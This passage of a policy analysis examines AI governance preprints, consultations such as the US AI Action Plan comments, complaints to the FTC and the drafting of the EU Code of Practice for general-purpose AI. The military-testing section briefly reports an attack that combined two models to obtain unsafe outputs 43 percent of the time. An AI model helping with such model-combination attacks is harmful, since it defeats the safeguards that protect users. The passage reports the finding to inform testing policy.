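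The method is sounder, and a cabinet office could keep the grid of scenarios, the five criteria and the rules while asking its own specialists for the ratings. The team recommends that one person argue each case in words and another turn the arguments into scores, so that differences between experts' scores reflect their judgement rather than how they use the scale. Britain already runs an exercise that would suit this method, the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026.

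Officials who adopt the method would still have to make some decisions themselves. Every scenario has equal weight, so adding three cyberattacks to the set would make whatever helps against cyberattacks seem more important. The matrix also describes what a response needs, but not what a particular government already has or when it should start building the rest.

Some of the paper's advice doesn't depend on the ranking. The team wants governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis, which costs little, and to check their contacts with AI companies and allied regulators before they need them. It cites research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during, not before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19.

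### A map of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues asked a more factual question, which suits a short project better. They wanted to know what rules "middle powers", which host no frontier developer but have some weight in AI policy, have made for general-purpose AI. They examined nineteen countries and territories plus the EU, looking at rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

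Five researchers divided the jurisdictions between them, so they needed a codebook, a set of written instructions for classifying what they found. They wrote fourteen major versions of it as they came across questions in the laws that they hadn't foreseen. They used an eight-step test to decide whether a document belonged in the study. They had to work from the official text, never from a summary or a news report, and they used the same search terms in every jurisdiction.

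The researchers also recorded an absence when they finished the prescribed search and found no rule in one of the four areas. Of the 587 records, 382 are provisions and 205 are absences. A recorded absence is more informative than a blank cell, which could mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. It is still weaker evidence than a provision, because an official can check a provision by reading the law but can't confirm an absence without repeating the search.

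The team then had experts check the results, through interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and written reports for the other seventeen jurisdictions. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, only guidance and a strategy, but the expert interviewed explained that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", which the codebook would have missed. Experts described similar cases in Chile and the United Arab Emirates. The interviews are too few to show how many other countries' "soft" rules are firmer in practice than on paper.

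The main finding is that these jurisdictions cover similar subjects with very different legal force. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Eleven have created a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office has powers to act on the results. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

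An official who quotes the count of sixteen should know what it includes. The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, and its results table adds up to sixteen only if Germany is counted on the basis of the EU law that binds it. The sixteen also include Chile, which has a bill but hasn't passed it. These problems don't change the broad picture.

The choice of framework also favours some jurisdictions. The team built its categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so it isn't surprising, as the team acknowledges, that the EU's rules cover them most completely. The team also checked its finding that most rules govern the use of AI rather than the building of models. It worried that this finding came from twelve documents included only because they defined a subclass such as generative AI, but the pattern held when it left them out.

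Specific comparisons between laws are probably the most useful part for a regulator. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though a developer can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and also requires the model to be state of the art and to pass a test of severity. A model between the two thresholds could therefore face extra duties in the EU but no equivalent ones in South Korea. With a Korean speaker's help, anyone can check this against the two laws in an afternoon.

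### Testing military AI agents

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* how much confidence today's tests can justify. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing tools and often keeping a memory of earlier work. Command and control means directing military forces. The question is practical because in June 2026 the US Department of War announced a system of agents that would scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing" of it.

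The team screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. It also held a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. The team found these people through personal relationships, which is quick, but people found this way tend to know each other and think alike. The effect on the findings is limited because the interviews mainly added context to the documents.

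The analysis then went through four steps:

1. List the properties that set agents apart, and work out what each testing practice assumes about the system under test.
2. Find where those properties break an assumption, and what might go wrong in the field as a result.
3. State what a tester would need to show instead.
4. Look for methods that could show it and, where none exists, for a management rule to cover the gap.

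This produced a list of eight assumptions that are harder to rely on when testing agents. One is that testers can sort situations into classes and try a single example from each. Suppose an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area and, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that screens the main force. Both count as "reassign a unit", so a tester might try only the harmless one.

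For seven of the eight assumptions, the team worked out ten narrower claims that better methods might support. For example, a tester might show that an agent stays within a defined mission, rather than that it is safe in general. The team also recommends giving test results an expiry date, reopening approval when the agent's behaviour changes, naming somebody responsible for any remaining uncertainty, and testing the assembled system as well as its parts. In an experiment the team cites, an attacker obtained unsafe results 43 percent of the time by combining two models that each complied less than 3 percent of the time alone.

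The team ran no tests of its own. It inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and it had no access to classified programmes, which may already have dealt with some of these weaknesses. Many of the remedies come from preprints and have not been tried under military conditions. The team did not fully assess the eighth assumption, that a human operator can supervise the system, although human oversight is half of what armed forces promise.

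A procurement official could turn the eight assumptions into questions for a supplier without accepting the rest of the argument. The paper gives no grounds for saying that any particular system has failed, or would fail, its tests.

### Checks a reader can make

A regulator can make some checks with little technical knowledge, because the answers are usually in the methods section, the acknowledgements or the statement on the use of AI.

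| | *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* | Schwab and colleagues | Richard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside input | Guidance and feedback from two people | Experts checked the findings on every jurisdiction | A dozen interviews |
| Evidence | 13 capabilities, each rated at most twice | 101 legal and policy documents | 26 documents, 240 practices |
| Main stated weakness | Too few ratings | Records what rules require, not what happens | No empirical testing |
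| Use of language models | Searching literature, drafting, editing, code, trial ratings | Finding and classifying provisions, translation, drafting | Searching literature, organising data, editing |

A large dataset can come from a small sample. The 240 testing practices come from 26 documents, so a convention shared by a few NATO publications could shape many of the practices. The number of independent sources or people behind a result is a safer guide to its reliability than the number of rows in the data.

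Outside input also varies in quality. Reviewers can improve a draft's writing without checking any of its numbers, whereas the country experts on the map had specific claims to confirm or correct. At least one of these experts had worked with the taskforce before. Michael Harré, whom the authors thank for helping with verification, also co-wrote the taskforce's earlier paper on incident escalation.

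*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a GovAI study, went through a more demanding review. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, reviewed Luca Righetti's numerical estimates and gave their own. Their median estimates were similar to his, according to GovAI, and everyone's forecasts were highly uncertain. This kind of review tests the numbers more directly than general comments on a draft. But eleven people is a small group, and any who read Righetti's figures before giving their own may have adjusted their estimates towards his.

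Two summaries of the study also give different headline figures. The estimated yearly risk rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent in one and from 0.15 to 1.0 percent in the other. Both report that the reviewers' medians were similar. An official who cites such an estimate should record its version and date, and preferably quote a range.

Adding reviewers would make the median less sensitive to one person's opinion, but it can't correct an error that most of them share. Another GovAI project, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, recruited 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. GovAI reports that language models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts didn't expect them to reach until after 2030.

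Declarations of interest are also worth checking, although they mostly concern money. The crisis-planning team declares no direct funding and no competing interests. It thanks Elizabeth Dearden-Williams for her guidance but doesn't name her employer, which Arcadia Impact's call for applicants gives as the UK AI Security Institute. Heather Frase is listed under Virginia Tech in that call and under Veraitech in the military paper, so a reader might want to know whether Veraitech sells testing services. The map draws heavily on definitions developed by The Future Society, where co-author Caio Machado works. None of this is improper, but an official can use it to judge whose view of the subject a paper is likely to reflect.

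### Language models in the research

All three teams disclosed that they used language models, but the disclosures aren't equally useful. The crisis-planning and military papers list the tasks in general terms and state that the authors verified the output. Schwab and her colleagues logged model use for each record. Researchers extracted 116 of the 587 records by hand and the other 471, or 80 percent, with help from Claude. Of those 471, 98 came from translated text.

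Drafting and copy-editing are the least worrying uses of Claude, since authors and readers can see a clumsy or wrong sentence. Classification is riskier. For the map, Claude proposed a value for each field and a researcher compared it with the original text before accepting it. That should catch most wrong classifications, but it is less likely to catch a provision that Claude missed, because the researcher has nothing to compare. The map would then record too many provisions as absent, and absences are already the hardest records for an outsider to confirm.

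Translation adds a further risk. Nobody on the team read Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean well enough to work in those languages, so Claude translated the texts and a second model, Mistral, helped check the translations by translating them back. Experts resolved some of the differences. South Korea is one of the map's most important cases because it is the only jurisdiction outside the EU with binding duties that run from defining general-purpose AI to assessment and evaluation. A regulator planning to copy the Korean approach should have a Korean lawyer read the decree first.

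The crisis-planning team also tried using language models as raters. The models could fill in the other four-fifths of the matrix very cheaply, but the team warns that somebody must first compare their ratings with experts' judgements. Without that check, completing the matrix would not make it more trustworthy.

### Should preprints inform rules?

Many scientists would object to giving a regulator any of these papers in its present form. No journal referee has examined them, and a figure can lose its caveats as it passes from a preprint into a briefing and then into a rule.

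Waiting for journal review also has a drawback. The map's researchers stopped collecting laws on 30 July 2026 and expect their findings to be out of date within months. Review often takes longer than that, so an official who waited for it might receive a carefully reviewed account of laws that had since changed. A draft posted in August at least reaches the official while it is still useful, and the authors invite corrections.

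The reply only works if people outside the team can check the draft. They can check the map fairly well because its lists of documents, definitions and public bodies are openly available. Its provision records are available only on request, and the military team also shares its data on request. Officials can look up a cited law or ask a supplier how it tests, but they have no comparable way to check whether a capability should have scored 2 or 3.

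Peer review would have missed some problems too. Two referees would not have reread 101 documents in several languages, and the country experts probably improved the map's accuracy more than a journal's review would have. Referees are better at questioning a method, and might well have asked the crisis-planning team how much of the agreement between its rules came from their overlap.

There are also options between no review and a journal. The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, opened a discussion in *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) on how it could review AI governance work well and in good time. Its notes from that discussion (The Unjournal, 2026) mention a review of a single important claim, taking about an hour, and a willingness to publish with only one evaluator when necessary. These were still proposals, but a ministry could already arrange short reviews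 of this kind. It might ask a specialist in Korean law about the computing threshold, or a test engineer whether the military paper describes current practice fairly. An hour's review would do little for the ranking of crisis capabilities, which mainly needs more ratings.

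## How does the analysis reach officials?

Some researchers help draft rules or take government jobs. In the four routes below, they only supply analysis, and officials make the decisions.

| Route | Who starts it | Form the analysis must take | What the official does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official as adviser | The research programme, which invites the official | A question and drafts that can still change | Helps set the question, comments on drafts, and may take ideas back to the office |
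| Closed briefing or roundtable | Either side | A talk or short note, with somebody present to answer questions | Listens and asks questions in private |
| Written consultation | A public body, through a notice with a deadline | A written reply to the notice, with evidence and specific requests | Sorts and weighs the replies, then writes the rule or plan |
| Complaint | The outside group | Facts suggesting that a named company broke an existing law | Decides whether to investigate, then gathers evidence independently |

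### An official as adviser

Elizabeth Dearden-Williams of the UK AI Security Institute advised the volunteers who wrote *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. She and the taskforce's other advisers were involved before any of the volunteers were.

An adviser who works in government sees a paper's method months before publication and can use it in her own work without citing anyone. This is the easiest way for an official to use the research, and it is also the hardest for an outsider to detect. The adviser can also give the research team ideas, so a later resemblance between the paper and her institute's work would be weak evidence that the paper influenced the institute.

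In this case, the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, about two months before the taskforce's paper. It developed the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and others, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. The volunteers then checked their crises against the government's five scenarios and judged that each crisis could happen in at least two of them. The visible influence therefore ran from the government to the paper, through a published document that the team could have read without an adviser.

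The AI Security Institute doesn't appear to have made any public use of the paper by early October 2026, but two months is a short time, and the institute may not be the most likely user. The authors regard the National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office led in 2026 with support from the Government Office for Science, as the only current British process that could cover sudden AI crises. They also found no body responsible for working out which capabilities departments need between them for AI. Even an enthusiastic adviser at the institute would have to persuade colleagues elsewhere in government.

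### Closed briefings and roundtables

Officials often approach researchers themselves. GovAI reports a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, from government bodies as well as AI companies. Some of its staff gave opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act through the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Officials who ask for help have a question to answer, so a short, direct reply is more useful to them than a paper.

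A research group that organises an event chooses the subject and the guests. GovAI describes four notable events from 2025, two of them closed and held under the Chatham House Rule. Under this rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. An official can then admit that a policy isn't working, and a company's employee can criticise their employer. But outsiders can't check whether any officials came.

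The first closed event was a reception in Paris on 7 February, alongside the international AI Action Summit. Guests discussed safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out what risks they will accept from a model. GovAI describes the guests as experts from academia and research organisations, and mentions no officials. The second was a roundtable on 11 September with the British Foreign Policy Group, where 10 to 15 experts discussed Britain's AI partnerships and whether the country could mediate between the United States and China. Its stated purpose was to inform research on those subjects, so the researchers were at least partly there to learn.

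GovAI's seminar of 31 July was closer to a briefing. Its researchers presented their work on how AI could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including forecasts of biological risk, then joined a discussion. The fourth event, on 10 November, reviewed the two years since the Bletchley summit on AI safety. It had the most senior officials, including Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung of the AI Security Institute, who also advises the prime minister on AI. Both gave talks. Their names on the programme show only that GovAI can attract such people, though they may well have learned something from the other speakers or over drinks.

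GovAI does not name any decision that followed from these events. A host would seldom know of one, because an official who changes her mind at a roundtable has no reason to report it. The benefit may also come much later, if she remembers whom to call when a question comes up in her work.

GovAI also teaches officials through a part-time remote course on AI policy, with guided reading, workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed it in 2025. GovAI planned a round from September to November 2026 for congressional and executive branch staff and think tank researchers. A course like this could affect how someone thinks about dozens of later decisions, so its effect on any one of them would be very hard to isolate.

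### The AI Action Plan, from notice to decision

Consultations are much better documented. On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested comments on which actions the plan should prioritise. It published the request through the coordination office of NITRD, the federal programme for networking and IT research.

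The comment period ended on 15 March, 37 days after it began. A taskforce project lasts 84 days, so a team that started on the day of the notice would have been less than halfway through by then. In practice, a group needed to have its analysis ready beforehand and could use the five weeks to turn it into a list of actions for the White House.

NITRD removed duplicates and submissions that didn't answer the request, along with proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material. That left 10,068 responses. The count may understate how many people took part, since several copies of one campaign letter could have been counted as one response. The White House (2025) published the comments in April and presented their number as a sign of deep public interest in AI. NITRD doesn't explain how officials weighed the responses.

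About a week after the release of the 10,000 submissions, the think tank IFP put a searchable database of the recommendations online to help officials find good ideas faster. This meant that one outside group was sorting the advice of all the others, and its choice of categories could affect which ideas an official noticed. IFP announced the tool before the plan came out, so we can't tell from the announcement whether anyone in the White House used it.

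According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025), officials would consider the replies again when they updated the government's strategic plan for AI research. A comment that failed to influence the Action Plan could therefore still influence the strategic plan.

The White House released the 28-page plan on 23 July, together with three executive orders. *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compares the plan with the comments. IAPP concentrated on the 755 comments from organisations and academics.

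| Subject | In the comments | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Very common | Included, building on two earlier executive orders |
| Data centres and energy | Common | Included, with faster permits and looser environmental rules |
| Work with companies and NIST, the federal standards institute | Wide support, also for NIST's risk framework | Included, but NIST is to remove mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework |
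| "Woke AI" | A priority for only a few organisations | A top priority |
| Pressure on states over their AI laws | Not a major theme | Agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds |
| Copyright | Raised by many organisations and nearly all individuals | Absent |
| A federal privacy law | Common | Absent |
| Guardrails for high-risk uses | Common | No general guardrails |

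The plan doesn't address copyright, the most common concern in the public comments. More than 9,000 individuals sent comments, over 90 percent of the total, and nearly all of them worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. Trump did discuss the subject in the speech that launched the plan, where he argued that enforcement shouldn't go so far as to hold back innovation. The administration seems to have disagreed with the objection rather than overlooked it.

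The matches are harder to interpret than the omissions. The administration had already signed the education orders, and it had made American dominance in AI its goal before it asked for any comments. It would probably have supported data centres even if nobody had written in. IAPP compared broad themes and doesn't give a count for each, so its analysis can't show whether a particular comment led to a particular action.

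*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) also mapped the views of different groups in the submissions. It concluded that the plan mainly reflects private-sector priorities, according to an automated summary on the website PulseAugur, which is weak evidence. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), written before the plan appeared, found that companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation but disagreed considerably beyond that. A plan that reflects private-sector priorities could therefore still disappoint many companies.

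Some other governments have explained better how they used public comments, and some worse. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Colombia's government published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed and claimed that the comments had improved it, but the structure and content of the draft stayed the same. Australia's government linked public concerns to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to design guardrails. After an earlier US consultation on openly available AI models, the agency's report didn't show how comments had influenced it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) did explain how its experts used the replies they received, though they had just over 60, and explaining is easier with fewer replies.

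### Whose comments change rules?

The Action Plan was advice to federal agencies and did not have the force of law. Most research on American consultations deals with binding rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to invite comments on such rules and consider them before it issues the final text, so comments should be most likely to have an effect there.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on whether comments influence agency rules. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. Yackee and colleagues later found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, influence final rules disproportionately. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with the resulting rules find weak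 links at best between what commenters request and what they get.

These findings are hard to reconcile, though part of the difference may come from the methods. A single changed definition can be worth a great deal to a company but hardly alter the text that the software compares, so the comparison can understate the company's influence. It can also overstate that influence when a final rule matches the company's comment, since the agency may have wanted the same thing all along.

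An agency can cite a group's comment in a final rule without being influenced by it. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that agencies want a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A research group cited in a final rule should therefore check what the agency did with its request before claiming influence.

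Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. What the officials remember valuing may differ from what changed their decisions.

Tran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that mass campaigns, in which many people send the same or nearly the same letter, have little measurable influence on final rules. This could be consistent with the finding that agencies respond to numbers, since an agency might notice fifty organisations that separately reach the same conclusion but pay little attention to fifty thousand copies of one letter.

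Tran and colleagues then studied what evidence commenters give regulators about AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 requests and proposed rules from ten federal agencies. After they excluded near-identical letters and very short submissions, most of which came from individuals, 2,664 comments remained. They used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy on 101 documents they had annotated by hand.

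University comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many, and those from trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

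If businesses have more influence while citing less, they probably don't win by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. A company can supply figures about its own products that nobody else has, and a count of citations would miss them. Tran and colleagues also point to industry's advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Their study covers the evidence that agencies received but can't show which evidence changed a rule. It also leaves out consultations that produced no government response.

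Preprints made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles. After adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation, Tran and colleagues found no significant difference between types of commenter. This is somewhat encouraging for taskforces, because an official who receives an unreviewed taskforce paper is getting a kind of evidence that is common in AI policy.

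Many commenters also cite themselves. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and these 38 included more civil society organisations than businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but the paper's results don't support this. Universities had written 40 percent of the research works they cited, while businesses had written 16 percent of theirs. If an institute's comment cites five of its own works, an official should count them as closer to one source than five.

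Good evidence may also reach only one political side. Furnas and colleagues found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different research, and that only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides. A group that wants its work to outlast an election has reason to send it to offices of both parties, in words each would be willing to use.

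The most useful lesson for a team with a finished paper is to answer the agency's own questions and ask for a specific change. For example, the incident escalation team could reply to a consultation on reporting rules with one sentence on stolen model weights, which an official could accept or reject. If the team attached the whole preprint instead, the official would have to work out what it wanted.

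### Complaints to an enforcement agency

An outside group can also file a complaint without waiting for a government to ask for its views. The group has to connect its facts to an existing law, which a general paper on the risks of frontier AI seldom does. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so a group complaining to it has to identify what a company did or claimed that might be unfair or deceptive. FTC staff can ignore the complaint, and if they investigate, they collect their own evidence.

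The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group with a student policy clinic, asked the FTC in March 2023 to investigate OpenAI. News organisations reported in July 2023 that the FTC was investigating the company.

The complaint may have prompted the investigation, but the four-month gap between them is equally consistent with other explanations. ChatGPT had become famous over the preceding winter, so the FTC's staff may have acted on what they read in the news. The press learned of the investigation in July, but the FTC could have opened it before the complaint arrived. The agency's interest may also have encouraged the complaint, since groups are more likely to file when they expect an agency to be receptive.

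The content of the FTC's questions to OpenAI would be better evidence than the dates. If the FTC asked about an unusual allegation that only the Center had made, the Center's complaint probably played some part. Questions about widely reported problems would be very weak evidence. An internal memo explaining why staff opened the case would be better evidence than the questions, but agencies seldom publish such memos.

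Even a successful complaint can lose its effect when the government changes. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure that they didn't rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review would cover the OpenAI investigation, which dates from that period. The White House also wanted to modify or set aside earlier FTC orders where appropriate, although IAPP points out that this is a complex process in which courts have a say.

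The Center had responded to the request for comments on that plan. Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that the Center sent ten points, including public safety, algorithmic fairness and the protection of rights. The White House then published a plan that had no general guardrails for high-risk uses and included a review that could end the investigation the Center had requested two years earlier.

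## What happens when outside researchers help to write the rules?

In 2024 and 2025 the European Union and California both gave outside experts work that officials usually do themselves. The EU's experts drafted a Code of Practice that AI companies can follow to meet their legal duties. California's experts wrote a report on the principles a law should follow, and the legislature then passed a law on much the same subjects. These researchers don't have to wait for an official to notice their paper, but officials choose them, set their task and decide what happens to the text.

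### Choosing the drafters of the EU Code

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models only in outline. For example, a provider must assess and reduce systemic risk, roughly the large-scale harm that the most capable models could do, but the Act doesn't specify how. The details are left to a Code of Practice, which the Act requires the European AI Office to arrange. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act allowed nine months for the drafting, starting when it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

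The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to apply by 25 August to chair or vice-chair one of four working groups. The Office chose among the volunteers for their expertise, their ability to run a large discussion and their independence. Candidates had to declare their interests and couldn't have any that might affect their impartiality. The Office said only that it might publish these declarations. It didn't pay the chairs, although the work took time every week until at least April 2025.

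The European Commission (2024) announced thirteen names on 30 September.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical measures against systemic risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
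| 4. Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

Most of them were academics, but several knew government well. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute while advising a minister, and Zacherl helped build its technical research team.

Other experts from any country could join the working groups as ordinary participants if they showed relevant expertise. The Office accepted publications or participation in a research programme as evidence, so someone who had written a taskforce paper might well have qualified. Campaign groups faced stricter conditions, because they had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group that the Code would affect.

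### Three drafts and a final text

Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting. By then the Commission had received almost 430 replies to a consultation, and the chairs used these to write the first draft. Each draft then went to the working groups, whose members could comment at a meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that develop the models. They used all of this feedback to write the next version.

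The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The working groups had discussed that draft in the week of 18 November, and the second draft came out on 19 December. If the thirteen unpaid chairs had shared the submissions equally, each would have had about 27 to read in about a month, along with the meetings and their normal jobs.

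The third draft followed on 11 March 2025. It had two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and sixteen on safety and security for the few whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission planned to have a final text by May but published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

### How discrimination became an optional risk

The list of systemic risks was among the most disputed parts of the Code because it determines what providers must look for in their models. One entry changed as follows.

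| Version | Date | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks, as large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Still on that list, next to a new and weaker category of additional risks |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Moved to the risks that providers may consider |
| Final text | July 2025 | Not on the required list, but providers must also look for systemic risks beyond it |

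After the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to widen the entry by removing the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It argued that a threshold of scale could leave small minorities unprotected, and that nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models. Google and Microsoft instead asked, in identical wording, for the entry to become optional, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying.

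The third draft made the change the companies wanted, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The investigators found the request in papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments, not to the chairs. The governments could still have passed it on to the chairs, who met national representatives in January 2025, according to the timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The companies could also have made the request in their workshops.

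There was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Office's call had defined systemic risks partly as risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A fairly weak model can discriminate on a large scale if enough employers use it, so discrimination may not qualify on a strict reading, which the drafters seem to have adopted. The Center for Democracy and Technology called that reading too narrow in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) and pointed out that the Act itself gives harmful bias as an example of a systemic risk. The drafters also argued that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products on it should answer for uses that violate human rights.

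The legal argument was available before the companies lobbied, and the chairs might have accepted it without the lobbying. But they had the same definition when they wrote the first two drafts, and they kept discrimination on the list both times. The companies' objections and the political pressure on the Commission that winter to regulate less are both plausible reasons why the chairs changed their minds between December and March. The drafts alone don't show which of these mattered.

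Opponents then won back part of what they had lost. Civil society participants warned in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that providers could refuse to give other developers information about any optional risk they hadn't selected. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also objected. The final Code keeps fundamental rights off the required list, but providers must also list other potentially systemic risks that could stem from the model. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as an attempt at compromise. The provider still makes the first judgement about whether discrimination belongs on its list.

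### What a vice-chair could decide

Markus Anderljung, who leads policy and research at GovAI, was a vice-chair of the fourth working group, which dealt with how companies manage risk internally and how they track and report serious incidents. He could summarise the comments, propose wording, question companies at the workshops and argue with the other drafters about the result. Summarising hundreds of submissions gives a drafter considerable power, since few people will read the originals.

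But he shared that power with Schaake, who chaired the group, and with Reuel, the other vice-chair. One of the chairs also coordinated the drafts across all four groups, in close cooperation with the AI Office. The second group was responsible for the list of systemic risks and worked from a proposal by the Office. The Act had already fixed the duties. Once the drafters had finished, the Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would judge whether the Code was adequate, and Anderljung had no vote in that decision. If they found the Code inadequate, the Commission could write its own common rules.

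Outsiders can't tell which sentences he wrote because the chairs and vice-chairs published each draft jointly. GovAI reports his role fairly. It says he served as a vice-chair and describes the Code's purpose, but doesn't attribute any clause to him. Showing that he shaped a specific commitment would require notes or messages from the drafting, or another drafter's account.

GovAI probably also gained knowledge that it could use later, because people who took part in the drafting know which details were left vague, and why. The taskforce paper on internal audit, on which a GovAI researcher advised, dealt with a gap in the Code's commitment 8. That commitment covers responsibility for managing risk, which falls within the remit of Anderljung's group. GovAI also planned to spend part of 2026 studying how companies can comply with new legal requirements in the EU, California and New York.

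During 2025 GovAI researchers also gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, while Anderljung was helping to write rules for such companies. This experience can keep drafters from demanding things companies cannot do, but it may also make them too sympathetic to the companies' difficulties. The selection criteria covered only interests that candidates already had. Rajkumar was a doctoral student at Cambridge when the AI Office chose him. By November 2025, four months after the final text, he was working on international policy at Anthropic, one of the companies the Code covers. His move illustrates how few people have the expertise for this work and how easily they move between research, rule-writing and industry, but it is no evidence that he favoured Anthropic as a drafter.

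### Complaints from both sides

In their April 2025 investigation, the campaigners accepted that the process had included many groups but complained that companies had much better access to the chairs. The model developers had their own workshops, and fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations took part only in larger online meetings, where they couldn't unmute themselves or use a chat. They had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office would normally take the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

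Companies also complained. Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the rules as overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

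Google was right about the numbers, but they mattered less than it implied because participants didn't vote on the text. The chairs decided what to take from the comments, so an hour of their attention mattered more than a hundred additional names on the list of participants. The campaigners have the better argument on this point, though they rely partly on anonymous sources and have a clear position of their own. The AI Office's call confirms that only providers were promised separate workshops in every round.

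Before anyone applied, the Commission had explained that the workshops were needed because companies would have to carry out the Code, so the drafters should hear from them directly. It also promised openness, and in December 2024 it announced that all participants would receive the minutes. The investigators' sources said the minutes never arrived. In March the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). These answered part of the complaint, but they came very late.

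Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, promised companies in February 2025 that the Code wouldn't create "any extra burden". The third draft then softened several demands. On copyright, for instance, developers no longer had to check third-party datasets with "due diligence", but only to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about them. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access, this time to the final stage.

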